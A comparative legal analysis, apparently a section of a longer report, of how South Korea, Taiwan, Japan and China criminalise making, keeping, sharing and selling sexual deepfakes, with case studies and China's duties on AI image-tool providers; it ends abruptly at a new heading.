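Taiwan's false sexual image offence, in force since 10 February 2023, still requires an intent to share the image, a requirement South Korea has removed. A maker faces up to five years in prison, or seven if he sought a profit, but only if he intended to distribute the image, hand it over, display it or otherwise let others see it. Because intent to hand it over is enough, the planned audience can be small. A man who meant to keep his images to himself commits no crime under the article. Prosecutors can act without a complaint from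 the victim.

The Taipei Times reported that the cabinet's drafts of March 2022 would punish the "production or dissemination" of deepfakes, with no mention of intent. The article that the legislature passed ten months later includes the intent requirement, and the official reasons help to explain it. They describe synthetic sexual images as hard to tell from real ones and easy to spread, and attribute the victim's embarrassment and fear to people who share such images or make them in order to share. *不實影像之刑事規制* (張明偉, 2024), an article in the Taiwanese bar association's journal, quotes the passage.

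Obscenity law already had the same structure. Article 235 of Taiwan's Criminal Code punishes people who spread obscene material, and those who make or possess it with intent to spread it. In Interpretation No. 617, the constitutional court described making and possession as preparatory steps, which the legislature may treat as seriously as distribution. If making a deepfake is likewise preparation for sharing it, this rationale does not cover an image that its maker never means to share. The drafters probably reasoned this way, though the official reasons do not discuss private making.

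Shih defends the article on the ground that someone who circulates a deepfake in effect speaks for the victim. That argument supports the same limit, because someone who keeps an image private communicates nothing to others. Taiwan does not apply this reasoning to genuine images, however. Under Article 319-1, secretly recording a real person's sexual image carries up to three years in prison even if the recorder never shows it to anyone, and up to five if he intended to share it. This may be because a secret recording intrudes on a private moment before anyone watches it, whereas someone can make a fake from an ordinary portrait.

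### Japan and the Tottori ordinance

Japan has no national offence of making or keeping a sexual deepfake of an adult. Article 175 of the Penal Code covers the circulation of obscene material. 川田 explains in *改正刑法一七五条の意義と問題点* that legislators amended it in 2011 because the old wording dealt with physical objects and did not clearly cover electronic data. The amended article covers storing obscene data only if the person plans to distribute it for payment. A 2023 law punishes secret sexual filming, but only when someone films an actual body. The maximum penalty is three years in prison or a fine of 3 million yen, according to the justice ministry's outline of the bill.

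Children have more protection in Tottori, a Japanese prefecture. An amendment to its ordinance on the healthy development of young people took effect on 1 April 2025. The prefecture made clear that "child pornography" includes AI images based on a real young person's face, and banned making, producing or providing such images of young people in Tottori, according to 鳥取県's *SNSやAI等のデジタル技術を使った青少年の犯罪被害の防止*. Making an image is therefore a breach even if the maker never sends it to anyone. The ban does not include simply keeping an image that somebody else made.

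The prefecture had first surveyed residents online, in January 2025. Of the 400 respondents, 93.5% favoured a ban on making and sharing these images, and 92.8% favoured penalties. Opinion was more divided among the 67 people who sent written comments. According to the prefecture's report on the consultation, one view was that defamation law was the proper remedy for composite images, and another was that a youth ordinance was the wrong instrument because adults are victims too.

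A second amendment, in August 2025, added penalties to the ban, according to *Some minors in Japan using AI to generate sexual images of peers* (Murakami, 2025). It also allows officials to order an offender to delete or dispose of an image. In *議案第18号「鳥取県青少年健全育成条例の一部を改正する条例」に対する附帯意見* (鳥取県議会, 2025), the prefectural assembly asked officials to use objective and transparent criteria for these orders, and to do more for victims than order deletion.

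Tottori's officials recognised that a prefecture's powers are limited. In April 2025 they asked the justice minister to make clear that the national child pornography law covers AI images in which a real child's face is recognisable. They also asked the ministry to consider punishing the creation of digital files as well as physical objects. The Nagoya judgment has since supported their position on recognisable children, but it does not protect adults.

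### Detention and civil claims in China

Chinese criminal law covers people who make obscene material for profit or who spread it, so it doesn't cover someone who makes an image only for private use. Bamboo writes that, without proof of mass circulation or profit, the usual penalty for a sexual deepfake in China is at most 15 days' administrative detention, which the police impose without a trial.

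That ceiling matches the one in the Public Security Administration Punishments Law, whose revised version took effect on 1 January 2026. The law allows 10 to 15 days' detention for making, copying or selling obscene pictures, or for spreading obscene information online, and up to five days or a fine in minor cases. The provision does not require an intention to share. On paper, then, the police could detain a man for making an obscene picture that he kept to himself, though a simple nude might not count as obscene. The law has a separate penalty for secretly photographing people or spreading their private affairs, but it does not fit fabricated pictures well.

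The depicted person may have a better claim in civil law. Article 1019 of the Civil Code forbids anyone to make, use or publish another person's portrait without consent, unless a statute allows it, so making one can be an infringement by itself. The Supreme People's Court's opinion of September 2026 also requires use or publication, so if the maker never showed the picture to anyone, the claimant would do better to rely on the Code. She would still have to find out about the picture, prove who made it and bring the case at her own expense.

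### One fake nude in four jurisdictions

Suppose a man uses an AI tool to turn an ordinary photograph of an adult colleague into a fake nude, which he keeps on his laptop and shows to nobody. Months later, another colleague borrows the laptop, finds the picture and tells the woman it depicts.

| Jurisdiction | Possible punishment | What she can do herself |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Up to 7 years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won | Report a crime, so that police can seize the laptop |
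| Taiwan | None, unless prosecutors prove that he meant others to see it; then up to 5 years | Ask a civil court for an order based on her personality rights |
| Japan | None | Bring a civil claim for damages |
| China | No crime; up to 15 days' detention if the picture is obscene | Sue for infringement of her portrait rights |

In South Korea the workmate should not face punishment, even without the word "knowingly" in the law, because he didn't know what he was opening. If he then copied the picture for himself, he would face up to three years in prison. In Taiwan the case would depend on evidence that the maker planned to share the picture, such as a message offering it to a friend. The woman pictured would be in the weakest position in Japan, where a civil court would have to put a value on the harm from a picture that one person saw by accident. If she were 17 and lived in Tottori, making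 the picture would break the prefecture's ordinance.

### Should private making be a crime?

The most practical reason for the Korean rule is that a maker's plans are hard to prove, and he can say he was just curious. The Seoul student's lawyer argued that nothing showed an intention to share. Before October 2024, that would probably have been a complete defence to the false video charge, despite the 1,141 files, but now it can only support a shorter sentence.

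However, the difficulty of proving intent to share does not by itself justify removing that requirement. If only sharing the image is wrong, a law without the requirement will convict some people who would never have shared anything. Supporters of such a law therefore need to explain why making the image is wrong even if it is never shared.

One argument for punishing people who make an image but never share it is that they have still violated the victim's dignity. Wang Shuwen, a Beijing lawyer whom 郝 interviewed about the Seoul case, says that making the image harms the victim for this reason, and cites a Korean scholar's view that nobody should be sexualised without consent. Taken literally, that view would also cover a fantasy, a diary entry or a private sketch, which almost nobody wants to punish. A deepfake differs from a fantasy because it exists outside the maker's head, and from most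 sketches because another person might take it for a photograph. But those differences matter mainly if someone else sees the image, so the dignity argument depends heavily on the risk that someone will.

Privately kept deepfakes can leak, because people copy files, lose laptops and fall out with friends who know their passwords. Nobody can reliably recall an image once it is online, so a law that applies only after a leak comes too late. Huang, in *Annual Review of Substantive Criminal Law*, a survey of Taiwan's 2023 reforms, justifies the offences on sexual images partly by the distress and even physical attacks that can follow when the public associates a person with sexual conduct. A leaked private image would cause the same harm. But criminal law does not usually punish people for keeping something just because it might hurt someone if they lost control of it, and nobody seems to have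 measured how often privately kept deepfakes leak.

백 and 박 also count fear as a harm. People worry that somebody has made an image of them or is keeping one, and blackmailers exploit this by pretending to have images that don't exist. In a South Korean education ministry survey published in December 2024, 86% of girls and 63% of boys said the school deepfake cases had made them anxious. A ban can do little about fear of images that nobody has found, but it helps a woman who has learned of one, because the police can take the device before the picture spreads. In Taiwan or Japan she has to go to a civil court or wait until whoever has the image does something worse. Letting the police act early is probably the best reason for a private-making offence, and it does not require a maximum penalty as high as South Korea's.

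Privacy is a stronger objection to criminalizing viewing than to criminalizing making. To prove viewing, the state has to establish what someone had on his screen at home, and one more viewing may add little to the victim's injury. Supporters can reply that viewers fund the trade, as the customers of the Telegram bots did, and that South Korea was already punishing people for watching secretly filmed images. This reply is more convincing for buyers and members of paid chat rooms than for someone who knowingly opens a free file once, who faces the same three-year maximum, although a judge can choose a fine.

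Taiwanese law also has a problem of proportion, according to 張明偉. Secretly photographing someone's real private parts carries up to three years in prison under an older article, while faking them carries up to five. The comparison is a little unfair, because the five-year maximum applies to people who intend to share the fake, and Article 319-1 sets the same maximum for recording a real person with that intention. But Article 319-1 also sets a lower maximum for recording without that intention, which suggests a better way to treat people who make fakes privately.

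South Korea sets the same maximum sentence for both and leaves judges to distinguish between them. Wang thought 18 months was rather light for the Seoul student. Others want the legislature to make the distinctions. Jeong Gyeong-hwan, a legal scholar whose criticisms 백 and 박 summarise, argues that the amended provisions are too vague about what they cover. He also wants them to distinguish degrees of guilt, since several people often take part in producing one deepfake.

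Many of the people caught under these laws are teenagers. When the South Korean cabinet approved the amendment on 10 October 2024, Prime Minister Han Duck-soo said that many perpetrators were minors who did not realise how serious the crime was, and that the authorities must never overlook offences committed out of "mere curiosity", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Strengthens Sentences for Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Materials*. 백 and 박 doubt this explanation because they read the education ministry's survey as evidence that young people already know these acts are wrong and hurtful. They would rather teach pupils how to respond when a classmate becomes a victim.

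An offence that covers making an image privately will apply to boys who are younger and have done less. Murakami describes a Japanese elementary school pupil who made a fake nude of an older girl from his sports class and told police that he liked her. He posted it in a group chat, but under a rule like South Korea's, making it would already have been illegal. Children under 14 have no criminal responsibility in Japan or South Korea, and juvenile courts can deal with older children without sending them to prison. The offenders' age is therefore a weak argument against banning private making, but a stronger one against adult consequences such as the sex-offender registration that followed the Seoul conviction. For a 14-year-old, an order to delete the image, which Tottori has the power to issue, would often be enough.

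Device searches raise a harder problem. Police can prove private making or possession only by searching someone's phone or computer, which also holds other private information about him and often his family. 대법원's *2023도11395* (2025), a ruling on secretly filmed videos and images of minors, shows how such cases might begin. A police tracking system detected someone downloading 90 files in about an hour through a file-sharing program. The internet account belonged to the defendant's wife, and the police used it to find the couple's address and his computer.

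Investigators' powers have grown along with the offences. According to 백 and 박, South Korea has extended undercover investigations, previously allowed only for digital sex crimes against minors, to cases with adult victims. Ryu Bu-gon, whom they cite, wants the country to consider letting police search suspects' devices remotely and in secret, as France and Germany allow for some serious crimes. Police don't need this power when a victim already knows about an image and reports it, and a court can require a warrant before they search the suspect's laptop. They would use remote searches mainly to look for images that no victim has reported. Without such searches, police will rarely learn of someone who makes images at home with an open-weight model, because he need not download or send any illegal file that a tracking system could detect.

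## Sharing and selling images

All four jurisdictions can punish a person who posts a sexual deepfake, and police can find evidence of the posting without searching the person's home. South Korea and Taiwan have specific offences for this. Prosecutors in Japan and China choose among older offences, and the one they choose determines the maximum prison sentence and whether the person depicted must file a complaint before they can charge the poster.

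| Jurisdiction | Charge | Maximum for sharing | Sharing for profit | Victim's complaint needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | False video offence | 7 years or 50 million won | At least 3 years | No |
| Taiwan | False sexual image offence | 5 years or NT$500,000 | Up to 7 years | No |
| Japan | Obscenity | 2 years, 2.5 million yen or both | Same | No |
| Japan | Defamation | 3 years or 500,000 yen | Same | Yes |
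| Japan | Child pornography (minors only) | 5 years, 5 million yen or both | Same | No |
| Japan | Copyright infringement | 10 years, 10 million yen or both | Same | Usually |
| China | Spreading obscene articles | 2 years | Up to life | No |
| China | Insult or defamation | 3 years | Same | Usually |
| China | Infringing personal information | 7 years | Same | No |

### South Korea's minimum sentence for sellers

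South Korea's false video offence applies to anyone who distributes a fake against the will of the person shown, even if that person consented to the editing. For example, a man commits the offence if his girlfriend lets him make a fake picture of her and he later sends it to his friends without asking her. The offence also covers people who distribute fakes that someone else made.

In South Korea, anyone who distributes a fake online for profit has faced at least three years in prison since 16 October 2024. Before that date the law set no minimum. Judges can still halve the minimum for mitigating circumstances, and they can suspend any prison sentence of three years or less. In June 2026 the Daegu High Court sentenced a defendant to two and a half years for making and selling fake videos of two K-pop singers (MLim, 2026, *Court Rules Prison Sentence For Creator Of Deepfake Content*). The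 singers' agency, which announced the verdict, did not explain why the term was under three years. The defendant may have sold the videos before the law changed, or the judges may have found mitigating circumstances.

Outside the profit offence, sentences vary widely. The Ulsan District Court gave a man who made and distributed fake nudes of the members of a girl group six months in prison, suspended for two years, and 40 hours of treatment (K-Soul, 2026, *Office Worker in His 30s Gets Suspended Prison Term*). A court in Incheon jailed a teenager for up to two years for putting the faces of five teachers on nude photographs and circulating them (김, 2026, *교사 5명 얼굴로 불법 합성물 만든 10대 징역형 법정구속*). The Seoul National University graduate whose case began the 2024 scandals received ten years at first instance, the full term prosecutors had requested (Daum, *SNU graduate sentenced to 10 years in prison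 over deepfakes*). Some of his victims were minors, and the court convicted him under the much harsher act that protects children and youths.

Most of this sharing happens in closed chat rooms, where police learn of it only if a member reports it or an officer gets in. In December 2025, Busan police got a court's permission to enter a Telegram room under false identities because members were distributing fakes there. *'AI 성착취물 유포' 현직 경찰관 구속* (채명준, 2026) reports that one of the people later arrested was a serving officer at a Seoul police station. He is suspected of making and distributing fake nudes of an acquaintance and of keeping about 5,600 illegal files, including sexual exploitation material of minors.

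### Taiwan before and after the new offence

Taiwan had not yet created its false sexual image offence when police searched the YouTuber's studio on 17 October 2021, so prosecutors had to use three other laws. According to the judgment of Taiwan's High Court (臺灣高等法院) of 28 December 2023, the YouTuber and his assistant began advertising short clips on Twitter and YouTube in July 2020. They sold access to longer clips through Telegram, charging ordinary members NT$800 and premium members NT$1,900. They took in NT$13.4 million, about US$480,000 at 2021 exchange rates.

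The judges convicted both men on 119 counts, one for each victim. The main charge was misuse of personal data. Taiwanese law treats a face as personal data because it identifies a person, and the two men had used their victims' faces without consent to enrich themselves and harm the victims. That offence carries up to five years in prison. The judges also found the men guilty of selling obscene images, which carries up to two years, and, on 83 of the counts, of aggravated defamation. The other 36 victims had not filed the complaint that a defamation charge requires.

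In July 2022, the first court sentenced the YouTuber to five months on each count, with a combined term of five and a half years. Taiwanese courts can let an offender pay a fine instead of serving any sentence of six months or less, and the judges allowed this for each count at NT$1,000 a day. He could have asked to replace the whole term with a fine of about NT$2 million, on top of what the court confiscated.

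Prosecutors appealed, and the High Court agreed that the sentences were too light. It also ruled that counts involving victims who had complained of defamation should not carry the same sentence as counts involving victims who had not. For the 83 counts with a complaint, it raised the YouTuber's sentence to seven months each, one month above the limit for paying a fine instead of going to prison. It combined these into five years, which he had to serve. For the other 36 counts, it set six months each, combined into one year and eight months, which he could still replace with a fine. The assistant got four and a half years, all of which could be replaced with a fine.

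The judges reasoned that the harm to the victims would grow because, as public attention to the case faded, people who came across the videos for the first time would not know they were fake. The court gave the two men little credit for signing settlements with 17 victims, because they had paid none of them by the end of the hearing and neither man had any assets in his own name.

Article 319-4, in force since February 2023, would have removed most of these complications. Sharing a fake that could harm the person shown carries up to five years in prison, and selling one carries up to seven years and a possible fine of NT$700,000. Taiwanese courts can convert a short sentence into a fine only if the offence has a maximum of five years or less, so a seller's prison sentence can no longer be converted. Prosecution also does not depend on which victims file complaints.

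In the official text of Taiwan's law from the Ministry of Justice, prosecutors need the victim's complaint for the basic offences of secretly recording a sexual image and sharing a genuine one without consent, but not for offences involving a fake. Legislators may have wanted to spare victims a trial about a real recording they would rather forget, though a trial about a fake can be just as unwelcome. In other respects the law is milder on fakes. A judge can impose a fine alone for sharing a fake, whereas sharing a genuine image always brings a prison sentence. Attempting to share a genuine image is also a crime, but Article 319-4, which covers fakes, has no rule against attempts. This mainly affects people who try and fail to forward a fake that somebody else made, since makers commit a crime as soon as they produce an image intending to share it.

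### Japan's choice of charges

Japanese police have mainly used obscenity and defamation charges against people who share fakes of adults. In October 2025 they arrested the man from Akita for displaying sexual images of three actresses on three occasions between January and June of that year. It was the first Japanese crackdown on celebrity deepfakes made with generative AI, according to Jiji Press' *Man Held in Japan over Female Celeb Deepfakes Made with AI* (2025). Subscribers to his premium plan could ask for particular celebrities. He told police he used the money for living costs and a student loan.

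In January 2026 Tokyo police arrested another 31-year-old, an unemployed man from Sapporo. They found some 520,000 fake images on his computer and believe he trained an AI model on pictures of about 300 actresses and pop idols. Jiji Press' *Tokyo Police Arrest Man over Sexual Deepfakes of Celebrities* reports that he uploaded at least 2,200 images to paid websites and had sales of about 11 million yen (US$70,000). The arrest concerned 14 images. A police spokesman quoted in AFP's *Japan arrests man over AI-generated celebrity porn* (2026) said the man was suspected of displaying obscene material.

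In August 2026, police in Tokyo made the third arrest, of a 32-year-old office worker from Himeji. He had allegedly used a subscription website to turn photographs of female athletes into nudes and posted about a third of his 300 images in online groups. One group was open to more than 1,000 people, as Japan Today's *Man arrested for using AI to create nude images* reports, and one victim was 12. Police used the child pornography law for the minors and defamation for the adults. Tokyo Weekender wrote that each of the three cases relied on a different legal theory, but police treated the other two, which both involved celebrities, as obscenity.

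Press accounts disagree about the adult victims. The Tokyo Reporter's *Hyogo man accused of creating AI deepfakes of female track athletes* (2026) describes three women in their 20s whose photographs showed them in high-school uniform, while Tokyo Weekender describes a woman in her 40s whose photograph dated from her first year of middle school. Both accounts involve photographs of girls under 18, so the police could perhaps have used the child pornography law for these women too. Japan's Supreme Court held in 2020 that the person shown need not still be a child when somebody makes the image.

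Defamation carries a longer maximum sentence than obscenity and treats the woman as the injured party, but she has to file a complaint, and a fake may have spread widely before she learns of it. Prosecutors also have to show that the picture is about her, which is easier if the suspect altered a real photograph of her, as in the Himeji case. In a Japan News article that The Star republished in October 2025, a senior Tokyo police official said that there was no clear standard for images generated from scratch and that nobody had yet been prosecuted for defamation over one. Takashi Nagase, a former judge, added that an image resembling a real person may not defame her if it is not actually of her.

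In Japan, copyright infringement carries the longest maximum sentence of these offences, ten years. Someone who puts a celebrity's face into a commercial adult video infringes the rights of the company that produced it, but the celebrity has no share in that claim. Tokyo police combined copyright and defamation charges in Japan's first arrests over deepfake pornography, in 2020. The copyright charge does not apply if the maker generates the whole scene with AI and copies nobody's footage.

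### Two proceedings in Hangzhou

Chinese criminal law punishes people who sell obscene material much more heavily than people who only share it. Selling it, or making it to sell, carries up to three years in prison in the least serious cases, three to ten years in serious ones and ten years to life in the worst. Sharing it without seeking profit is a crime only in serious cases and carries at most two years. Under a 2004 judicial interpretation, 20 videos or 200 pictures are enough to prosecute someone who sought profit, and the thresholds double for someone who did not.

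Police learned in August 2022 of a man in Hangzhou, China, who sold sexual deepfakes through chat groups, and they seized more than 1,200 videos and 1,600 images from the groups (Quan 2024, *Hangzhou man sentenced for deep-fake pornography*). Members paid 198 to 398 yuan, and he charged extra for custom videos. The deepfakes showed celebrities and private individuals, including women whom customers were attracted to. He also sold face-swapping software and tutorials. He told investigators that he had meant to promote the technology for legitimate uses but found pornography more profitable.

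In November 2023 the Xiaoshan District People's Court sentenced a man to seven years and three months in prison and fined him 60,000 yuan (US$8,300). His term is longer than the maximum for insult or for infringing personal information, so the court presumably convicted him of making and spreading obscene articles for profit.

Unlike that trial, a separate civil case dealt with the people in the videos. On 14 April 2023 the local prosecutors' office announced that it was considering a public-interest lawsuit, which an official body can bring on behalf of many people. It invited other eligible organisations to sue first, but none did, according to 海峡都市报 (2024), a newspaper in Fujian province. The prosecutors filed in June, and the Hangzhou Internet Court heard the case on 28 July. It was the first Chinese public-interest lawsuit over AI face-swapping and personal information. The court ordered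 the defendant to delete the personal information he had obtained illegally, apologise publicly and pay 60,000 yuan in compensation. Money from such lawsuits usually goes to public purposes, not to the individuals whose data the defendant used.

The prosecutors cited the videos he had made, but also argued that he had exposed an unknown number of other people to the same harm by passing on the means of violating their personal information. A criminal court that counts obscene files has no obvious way to take a tutorial into account, although a tutorial may lead to more fakes than the teacher would make himself.

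Buyers are harder to prosecute than sellers under Chinese law, because buying an obscene video for oneself is not a crime. A man who orders a fake of a woman he knows risks little under the Criminal Law, though she can sue him for infringing her portrait rights. In South Korea, he would face up to three years in prison for buying the video, and possibly more for commissioning it. In the Himeji case, Japanese police also referred to prosecutors a 17-year-old who had requested some of the images.

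### One picture in a group chat

Suppose the man who made a fake nude of his colleague posts it as a joke in a chat group of 15 co-workers.

| Jurisdiction | Most likely charge | Maximum | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | False video offence | 7 years or 50 million won | Almost none |
| Taiwan | False sexual image offence | 5 years or NT$500,000 | Showing that the image could harm her |
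| Japan | Defamation | 3 years or 500,000 yen | Her complaint, and whether the picture makes a claim about her |
| China | Detention by the police, without a trial | 15 days | Whether the picture is obscene |

In Taiwan, a man who keeps a sexual deepfake on his laptop is protected if prosecutors cannot show that he intended to share it. Once he posts it, they no longer have to infer his intent.

In South Korea, anyone who knowingly keeps a sexual deepfake that someone else has posted faces up to three years in prison, even if they saved it before possession became a crime. In *2026도541* (2026), the Supreme Court (대법원) considered the case of a man who had stored 195 deepfakes on his phone by December 2020. Police seized them in December 2024, two months after possession became a crime. A lower court had acquitted him of possession because he had done nothing new with the files since the law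 changed. The Supreme Court overturned that acquittal in April 2026, holding that continuing to keep the files during those two months was enough.

In Japan, the man might avoid a defamation charge if his joke caption admits that the picture is fake, because he would then have made no factual claim about his colleague. A prosecutor may have to fall back on insult, which carries at most one year in prison and, like defamation, requires her complaint. An obscenity charge would need an explicit picture, since police rarely act on pixelated ones. Both obscenity and defamation also require a public audience. Japanese judges have no fixed number for this, and whether 15 colleagues who all know one another would count is open to argument, though defamation can also cover a remark to a few people who are likely to repeat it.

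A single picture falls far below the Chinese thresholds for a crime. To get a conviction, the woman would normally have to prosecute him for insult herself, gather the evidence and persuade a court that the circumstances were serious. Guidance issued in September 2023 by China's highest court, its top prosecutors and the police ministry calls for heavier punishment for online abuse that uses deep synthesis, but it does not remove these requirements. Her civil claim is much stronger than before, because posting the picture meets the condition of use or publication in the Supreme People's Court's opinion.

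### What an obscenity charge leaves out

The Sapporo case involved pictures of about 300 women, but none of them is formally a victim of the offence for which police arrested the suspect, because that offence protects public morals. Prosecutors can therefore take the case to trial without telling the women, asking whether they want a trial or hearing how the offence affected them. This makes it harder for the women to seek compensation as part of the case, and the verdict would not establish that anyone had wronged them.

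Obscenity charges also don't depend on whether the people shown consented. In 2022 the Kyoto District Court convicted a man who had used AI to undo the pixelation in commercial adult videos and sold the results. He received two years in prison, suspended for three, for copyright infringement and displaying obscene material (SoraNews24's *Adult video mosaic destroyer's trial ends with guilty verdict* (2022)). An obscenity charge doesn't distinguish between these performers, who had agreed to appear in pornography but not in that form, and the actresses in the deepfakes, who had agreed to nothing.

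The charge also affects what a judge considers. In an obscenity case, the judge looks at how explicit the material is, how much of it there is and how much money it made. By those criteria, sending three hundred fake pictures of one schoolgirl to everybody in her year looks like a smaller crime than putting thousands of celebrity fakes on a paid website, though it may do more harm. The Taiwanese judges who raised the YouTuber's sentence could consider how long his victims would suffer because they were also applying personal data and defamation laws.

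While police were still investigating the YouTuber, two politicians he had depicted held a press conference to ask for a dedicated law, Hsieh reports in *Politicians urge stricter laws on 'deepfake' porn*. One called the videos "a sexual assault on women". The law at the time could treat the videos as obscene, defamatory or a misuse of data. After Taiwan's legislature passed the new offence in January 2023, it extended the Crime Victim Protection Act to victims of newer crimes such as revenge porn and authorised restraining orders on suspects for up to two years during a trial, according to the Taipei Times.

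### The case for relying on general laws

In its commentary on the Hangzhou case, the Fujian newspaper argued that China had no AI-specific law but that its existing laws were enough to punish people who misuse AI. The evidence supports this for large commercial sellers. The Hangzhou man received more than seven years and the Taiwanese YouTuber five, while the seller in Daegu received two and a half under a law designed for deepfakes. The cases differ too much in scale for a fair comparison, but the lack of a specific offence does not seem to have led to light sentences for the sellers in China and Taiwan.

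An obscenity charge also has practical advantages. Police do not have to find the women, and the women do not have to come forward. In the Akita case, identifying and interviewing 262 people would have taken a long time, and some of them might have preferred never to hear of the pictures. The man acquitted in Goyang faced only the false video charge. Korean law also punishes distributing obscene material online, by up to one year in prison, and under that charge it would not have mattered whether the women in his posts were real.

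Some general laws take consent into account. Under Taiwan's data protection law, the YouTuber's liability depended on whether he had permission to use each person's face, which is closer to what was wrong with his business than whether the images were obscene. The law applied to technology its drafters had not anticipated, and courts did not need to decide how realistic a fake has to be. A country with a strict data protection law and prosecutors willing to use it may need a deepfake offence less than Japan does.

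The general laws are weakest when somebody sends one picture to a few people who know the woman in it. The sender earns nothing, stays below the Chinese thresholds and may not have reached a public audience as Japanese law understands it. Most of the successful cases above involved people selling to strangers, but the offenders in the school cases are more often classmates and colleagues. A dedicated offence helps most when images are shared among acquaintances, and prosecutors can use it alongside older offences. In the South Korean case involving 195 stored fakes, they charged the defendant with the false video offence, distributing obscene material online and seven other offences.

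## China's duties on companies that offer AI image tools

Prosecutors can bring the charges described so far only after someone has made an image, but China also regulates the services used to make such images. A company that offers face-swapping to the Chinese public must identify its customers, check what they upload and label what they produce, even if nobody has complained about a fake.

The main rules are the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued with the industry and public security ministries on 25 November 2022. They took effect on 10 January 2023. None of their 25 articles mentions sexual images, but Article 6 bans anyone from using deep synthesis to make or spread information that other laws prohibit, including obscene material, or to harm other people's lawful rights, including the rights to their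 portrait and reputation.

### From sign-up to finished picture

A provider must first verify the customer's real identity, for example through a mobile phone number, an identity card number or the state's online identity service. A phone number is usually enough, because Chinese carriers register numbers under their owners' real names. Article 9 also bars providers from offering "information publication services" to anyone they have not verified.

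If the service can edit faces or voices, Article 14 requires the provider to prompt the customer to inform the person depicted and get that person's consent. AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), an unofficial translation, calls this "independent consent". The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022) uses "separate consent", which is closer to the term in the Personal Information Protection Law. Separate consent means agreeing to this particular use, rather than ticking a box under a long list of terms.

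This step protects the person in the photograph most directly, but it is weak. The provider has to remind the customer, but it does not have to contact the person depicted or ask for proof of consent. A pop-up notice probably satisfies the article, and a user who wants a fake nude of a colleague can click past it.

Article 10 is more demanding. Providers must review both what customers put in and what comes out, using software or staff. They must also keep logs and maintain a library of features that identify illegal and harmful content. When they find such content, they must deal with it, record it, report it to the authorities and act against the customer, with measures ranging from a warning to closing the account. The duty to review content is probably the most useful one against sexual deepfakes, because a filter can block nudity without anyone knowing whether the person in the photograph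 consented.

Companies must then label the finished picture. Article 16 requires a technical mark that does not interfere with use, and Article 17 requires a conspicuous label on face-swaps and other output that could mislead the public. Nobody may remove or hide either one. These labels address deception, which is only part of the harm. Labeling a nude as fake does little to help the woman it depicts if her coworkers are passing it around.

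The company also has duties that do not depend on any one customer. Article 15 requires it to carry out a security assessment of tools that generate or edit faces or voices, or to pay a professional body to do so. Articles 19 and 20 require services with "public opinion properties or capacity for social mobilization" to register their algorithms with the regulator and to assess new products under separate state rules. Registration is a filing rather than a licence, since providers have ten working days after launch to complete it.

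That threshold is based on a service's influence on the public and has little to do with the danger to the people depicted. An undressing service with a few hundred customers could argue that it doesn't mobilise the public. Only the Article 15 assessment depends on what a tool does to faces, and the company may carry out that assessment itself.

### Later rules

The interim measures on generative AI services, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), took effect on 15 August 2023. They ban services from generating obscene and pornographic content, among other things, and make the provider responsible for output as if it had produced the content itself. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop generating it, remove it, report it and correct the fault, for example by retraining the model. Few other duties in the Chinese scheme apply to the model itself.

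The 2023 measures also cover more foreign companies than the Deep Synthesis Provisions. The official Chinese text of the Provisions limits them to services provided within China, though AGORA's translation omits this limit. The 2023 measures apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in China, and the CAC can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks them. They exempt companies, universities and other institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

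Since 1 September 2025, the labelling measures, *人工智能生成合成内容标识办法* (2025), have required AI-generated content to carry both a label that people can see or hear and a hidden mark in the file's data. The hidden mark includes the provider's name or code and a number for the item. Platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden mark and, if they find it, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If a file has no mark but shows signs of AI, the platform must flag it as suspected AI content. A provider can supply a copy without the visible label if a customer asks, but must then keep a log for at least six months.

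The hidden mark probably helps victims more than the visible one because investigators can use it to identify the provider, then use the provider's logs and identity checks to find the customer. Liang Zheng, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *It's my face, but it's not me* (Wu, 2025) that hidden marks let platforms detect synthetic content when someone uploads it and can also serve as evidence in court.

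Rules made or drafted in 2026 add to these duties. The one already in force took effect on 15 July and covers AI companions that imitate a human personality. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭倩, 2026) reports that it bans companions from producing verbal abuse, drawing out users' private information or making them emotionally dependent, and adds further assessment and filing duties. It does little about deepfakes because it mainly protects the person talking to the companion, not a third person whose picture the user uploads.

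A draft on "digital humans", virtual figures that look and behave like people, would go further. The CAC published it in April 2026 and took comments until 6 May. The draft would ban sexual innuendo, according to China Daily's *Draft rules to regulate digital human services*, and would require explicit consent before anyone builds a figure from a person's likeness or voice. Providers would have to delete the personal data if the person withdrew consent, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures* (2026).

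Both points would go further than the current law. A ban on innuendo would cover suggestive fakes that are not obscene under criminal law, and a ban on using a likeness without consent is stricter than a duty to remind the customer. However, the draft may not cover single images, because a still picture does not move, speak or interact. The government had not adopted the draft by early August. A separate draft law against online abuse would ban people from using deepfakes for such abuse, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

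### Who is covered, and the penalties

The Deep Synthesis Provisions define a provider as any organisation or individual that offers deep synthesis services, so one person running a bot is a provider, just as a large company is. According to the law-firm guide *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解石坡, 任正奇 and 周浪西, 2026), the Provisions cover short-video platforms, AI dubbing and virtual-idol apps.

| Who | Role | Main duties |
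|---|---|---|
| Service provider | Offers the tool to customers | Identity checks, review, logs, labels, a complaints channel |
| Technical supporter | Supplies the technology behind someone else's service | Lawful training data, consent prompts, security assessment, filing |
| User | Makes, copies or publishes content | No prohibited content; no tampering with labels; declare AI content when posting it |
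| App store | Distributes the tool | Check assessments and filings before listing an app; remove those that break the rules |
| Content platform | Carries the finished image | Look for hidden marks and tell viewers what is AI-generated |

Under the Provisions, inspectors who find a serious security risk can make a provider stop registering new users or suspend other parts of its service. The Provisions set no fines of their own, and Article 22 refers to other laws for these. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about US$1.4 million) in the most serious cases of failing to stop prohibited content. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a company that misuses facial data can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. The person depicted has a right to complain to the provider but has to go to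 a civil court for compensation.

### App removals and campaigns

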